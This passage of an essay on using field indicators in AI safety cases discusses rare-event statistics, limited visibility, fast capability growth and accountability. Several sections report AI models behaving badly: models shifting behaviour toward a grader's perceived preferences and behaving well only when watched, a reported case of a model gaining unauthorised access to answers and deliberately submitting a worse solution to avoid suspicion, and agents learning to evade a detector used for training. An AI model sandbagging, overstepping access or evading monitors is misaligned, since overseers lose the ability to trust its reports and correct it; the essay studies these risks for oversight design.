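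Field indicators suit some kinds of deliberate misuse better than others. Fraudsters and spammers commit thousands of small offences with similar methods, so a developer can track them and learn from each case. A monthly count of dangerous answers is unlikely to reveal a change in how many go to skilled attackers who want help with a weapon. Suppose 1,000 dangerous answers get past the safeguards each month, nearly all to curious people and one to a skilled attacker. If the number going to skilled attackers triples, the total rises to 1,002, but chance alone typically moves it by about 30 from month to month. A skilled attacker can also practise on a downloaded model, so the first event the developer sees may be the serious one.

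A developer can stage attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do, but it can stage only the attacks it has thought of.

A single catastrophic event might come with no warnings at all. The developer then has only the record of tasks without a catastrophe, which is weak evidence on its own. If every possible rate of catastrophe seems equally likely at the start, and the model has completed *n* tasks without one, the chance that it completes another *m* tasks safely is

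$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

A record of a billion safe tasks would therefore give only a 50% chance of completing the next billion safely. A 95% chance would require a record of 19 billion. The developer may have good reasons, such as the model's training or limits on its access, to believe that a catastrophe is far less likely than these figures imply. In that case, those reasons are the main grounds for deployment, and the field record is only supporting evidence.

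Choosing a threshold for catastrophes is also hard. A risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would be unacceptable. They turn to the British regulatory principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle can guide decisions about safeguards, but it does not provide a numerical threshold to compare with a count.

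The premise is most plausible for an agent with fixed access to systems that its users can restore, such as one that edits code on a company's test servers. Its mistakes are frequent enough to count, and the severe ones probably have much the same causes as the minor ones.

### What the developer can see

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that define the model, cannot track what happens on other people's computers or withdraw the model. Even when a model is not downloadable, businesses may run it in private systems or have contracts that stop the developer from reading their data.

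If the hidden tasks were like the visible ones, this would matter less. Suppose the developer can read the logs for 60% of the coding agent's tasks and finds 0.5 destructive events per 100,000, half the allowed rate. The other 40% come from businesses that give the agent access to more valuable systems, and the rate there is 2.5. The overall rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.3$$

per 100,000, so the claim is false even though the visible data look good.

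To protect privacy, a customer could run the detector on its own systems, have its own staff review the flags, and send the developer only the number of tasks and the number of confirmed events. Nobody at the developer would read the logs, but the developer would have to trust the customer's reviewers, who may be careless or prefer not to report embarrassing mistakes.

Alternatively, each company that uses the model could write its own safety case with its own indicators. A bank that runs an agent on its accounts can see both the agent's commands and any money that later goes missing, whereas the developer may see only the commands. But a single customer runs relatively few tasks. If a fault causes one severe event in 10 million tasks, a bank that runs 100,000 tasks a year would expect to see it once a century. A hundred such banks would expect one event a year between them, but they would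 all learn from it only if they shared their data.

Visibility is best where one large organisation runs the agent on its own systems and can check the results. Even then, somebody has to look at the logs. Anthropic discovered real attacks when it searched its old test transcripts.

### Whether anything stays the same for long enough

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

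Longer tasks give an agent more chances to do damage, and people who trust it with a day's work are likely to give it more access. Last year's record of one-hour tasks is therefore weak evidence about this year's longer ones. This problem is worse for rarer events. Suppose a product completes a billion tasks a month, and its developer claims that it causes no more than one severe event per billion tasks. To support this claim with 95% confidence, the developer would need three months without an event. At the pace METR reports, the time horizon would grow by about 80% in that time.

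*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might have biased the doubling time.

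Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, is 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

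If Naam is right, developers have more time to count than METR's pace implies. But they don't need to settle this, because they can use their logs to measure how long their own users' tasks are and how quickly that is changing. A developer could make task length an indicator too, by claiming that the safety case covers tasks of up to 200 commands and counting the tasks that are longer.

Driverless cars have a milder version of the same problem. The summary of the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) criticises safety studies that ignore software changes, and warns that past performance does not prove safety at massive scale or in new cities with different conditions. A general-purpose model can encounter new conditions without anyone deciding to expand the service, for example when a popular video teaches people a new way to use it.

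When a system is heavily used, its developer can detect changes in the rate of frequent events quickly, even if the system is updated often. At the allowed rate, the coding agent's developer would confirm about 6 destructive events every two days. An alarm set at 13 events would go off by chance in about 0.9% of two-day periods at that rate, and in about 91% of them if the rate tripled. A developer that releases a new version every month could therefore discover a large decline in safety within days if its reviewers keep up, but it could not learn as much about severe events in that time.

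A business can also avoid some of the change by keeping one version of a model in one narrow, high-volume job, such as sorting invoices. The record it builds up then applies to the system it is running. But the business goes without the improvements in newer versions, which may include safety fixes.

### Whether users and models adapt to the measurement

Attackers can deliberately change their wording until a detector stops flagging it, so the count of flagged attacks falls while the danger grows. Ordinary users can have a similar effect without meaning harm, for example by switching off a permission check that keeps interrupting them.

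The model may adapt as well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to pursue high scores from the process that grades their answers. These models are difficult to detect because, when the grading process rewards the behaviour developers intended, they behave identically to models that aim to do what developers intended.

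The researchers therefore separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents to teach it that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

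| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. Training that specifically encourages cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its average shift toward those preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

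Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a possible grader, so their results matter for field indicators. The later version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this might behave well as long as it believed a monitor was watching for bad behaviour. The indicator would then give a good reading, but that reading would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it believes there is no monitor. More generally, models may behave differently when they believe someone is observing them.

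This evidence is limited because the researchers tested unreleased, intermediate versions of the models without safety training, mainly on coding tasks. They also did not test how the models respond to a real deployment monitor. But they cite a case reported by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

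Developers can easily make this problem worse by training a model on the events that their indicator catches. Suppose the coding agent causes 100 destructive events a month, of which the detector catches 90. The company trains the agent on those 90, and the agent mainly learns to avoid the kinds of events that the detector catches. Detected events fall to 30 a month, but undetected events rise from 10 to 50. If the company still assumes that it catches 90% of events, it will estimate a total of 33, a fall of 67%. The true total is 80, a fall of only 20%.

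To guard against this, the company can keep a second measure that it never uses for training, such as the number of files that users ask it to restore. If detected events fall by two-thirds but restore requests barely change, the agent has probably learned to avoid the detector. A measure of damage is harder to evade than a measure of suspicious commands, because deleting a database causes the same loss whichever command the agent uses. However, such a measure only captures damage that somebody eventually notices.

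Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this is not enough. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where it had written nothing about one. Asking a model directly is also unreliable. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 an explicit choice between what users preferred and what the grader preferred, it treated the choice as a test and did what the users wanted. A developer could repeat the experiment with invented documents on each new version, but this takes more work than reading a log, and an outsider usually could not do it.

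Adaptation is least worrying for a job like reconciling a company's accounts, where the result can be checked against an independent record and few users have a reason to defeat the check. It is most worrying where attackers are looking for gaps, or where the developer uses the same detector for training and measurement.

### Responding before the harm is irreversible

A fast response limits the damage from frequent, moderate events. If the coding agent's rate of destructive actions triples, and the developer takes two days to detect this and one more to restore the earlier version, users suffer about 20 extra events. That may be tolerable if each event wastes an afternoon of someone's time, but not if one of them could shut down a hospital.

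Some harm also happens before anyone can act on an indicator. For example, real systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package before its host removed it. Developers also cannot take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them, or recall model weights once they are published. Preventing such harm requires a safeguard that blocks the action beforehand, and an indicator can only show whether that safeguard is working.

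Developers can reduce the possible damage by releasing a new version to a small share of users first, but they then learn more slowly. The two-day count above needs about 670,000 tasks. Collecting that many takes 20 days if 10% of tasks go to the new version, and 200 days if 1% do. By then, the developer would probably have replaced that version.

Restoring an earlier version also helps only if that version was safer. If the violation comes from a new way of using the model, the earlier version may have the same problem, in which case the developer has to restrict what people can do with the model. A developer can respond best when it hosts the model, can restrict it within hours, and limits the agent to reversible actions.

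### Whether anyone has to act on a violation

Feakins and colleagues explain that in traditional safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. At an AI company, this person usually works for the business that would lose money by withdrawing the product. Car makers can derive specific requirements from established standards and regulations, but Feakins and colleagues say that frontier AI has no equivalents yet. An AI developer that violates its own threshold can therefore often explain the violation away or change the threshold.

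A company may resist binding itself because a false alarm could force it to withdraw a safe product. This risk is small for the coding agent, which would exceed the threshold only about once every eight years if it exactly met its claim. If the agreed response is to restrict the agent's access until engineers have investigated, the company can probably tolerate an occasional false alarm. An automatic shutdown after every violation would be much harder to accept, especially for a company with dozens of indicators.

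Outsiders can pressure a company over a violation only if they can find out about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how difficult this can be, even with unusually good access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted parts of the report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, mainly to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

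Field indicators might avoid some of this secrecy. A competitor would learn very little about how to train a better model from a monthly count of destructive actions, along with its threshold and the number of tasks. Publishing the count could still embarrass the company or drive away customers, so few developers are likely to do it voluntarily. A company could instead give its thresholds to a regulator before release and report every violation confidentially.

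The assessment also shows why a fixed threshold is not always possible. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. A deleted database is much easier to classify than a change in the pace of research. If deciding whether a violation occurred requires a difficult judgement, a company that wants to continue can usually find a reason to do so.

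Someone is most likely to act on a crossed threshold when a customer or regulator has power over the company running the agent. A bank can refuse to renew its contract with a developer whose system exceeds an agreed error rate, and the bank's regulator can order the bank to fix the system or stop using it. Someone who uses the same model at home can cancel a subscription, but has no way of knowing that a threshold was crossed.
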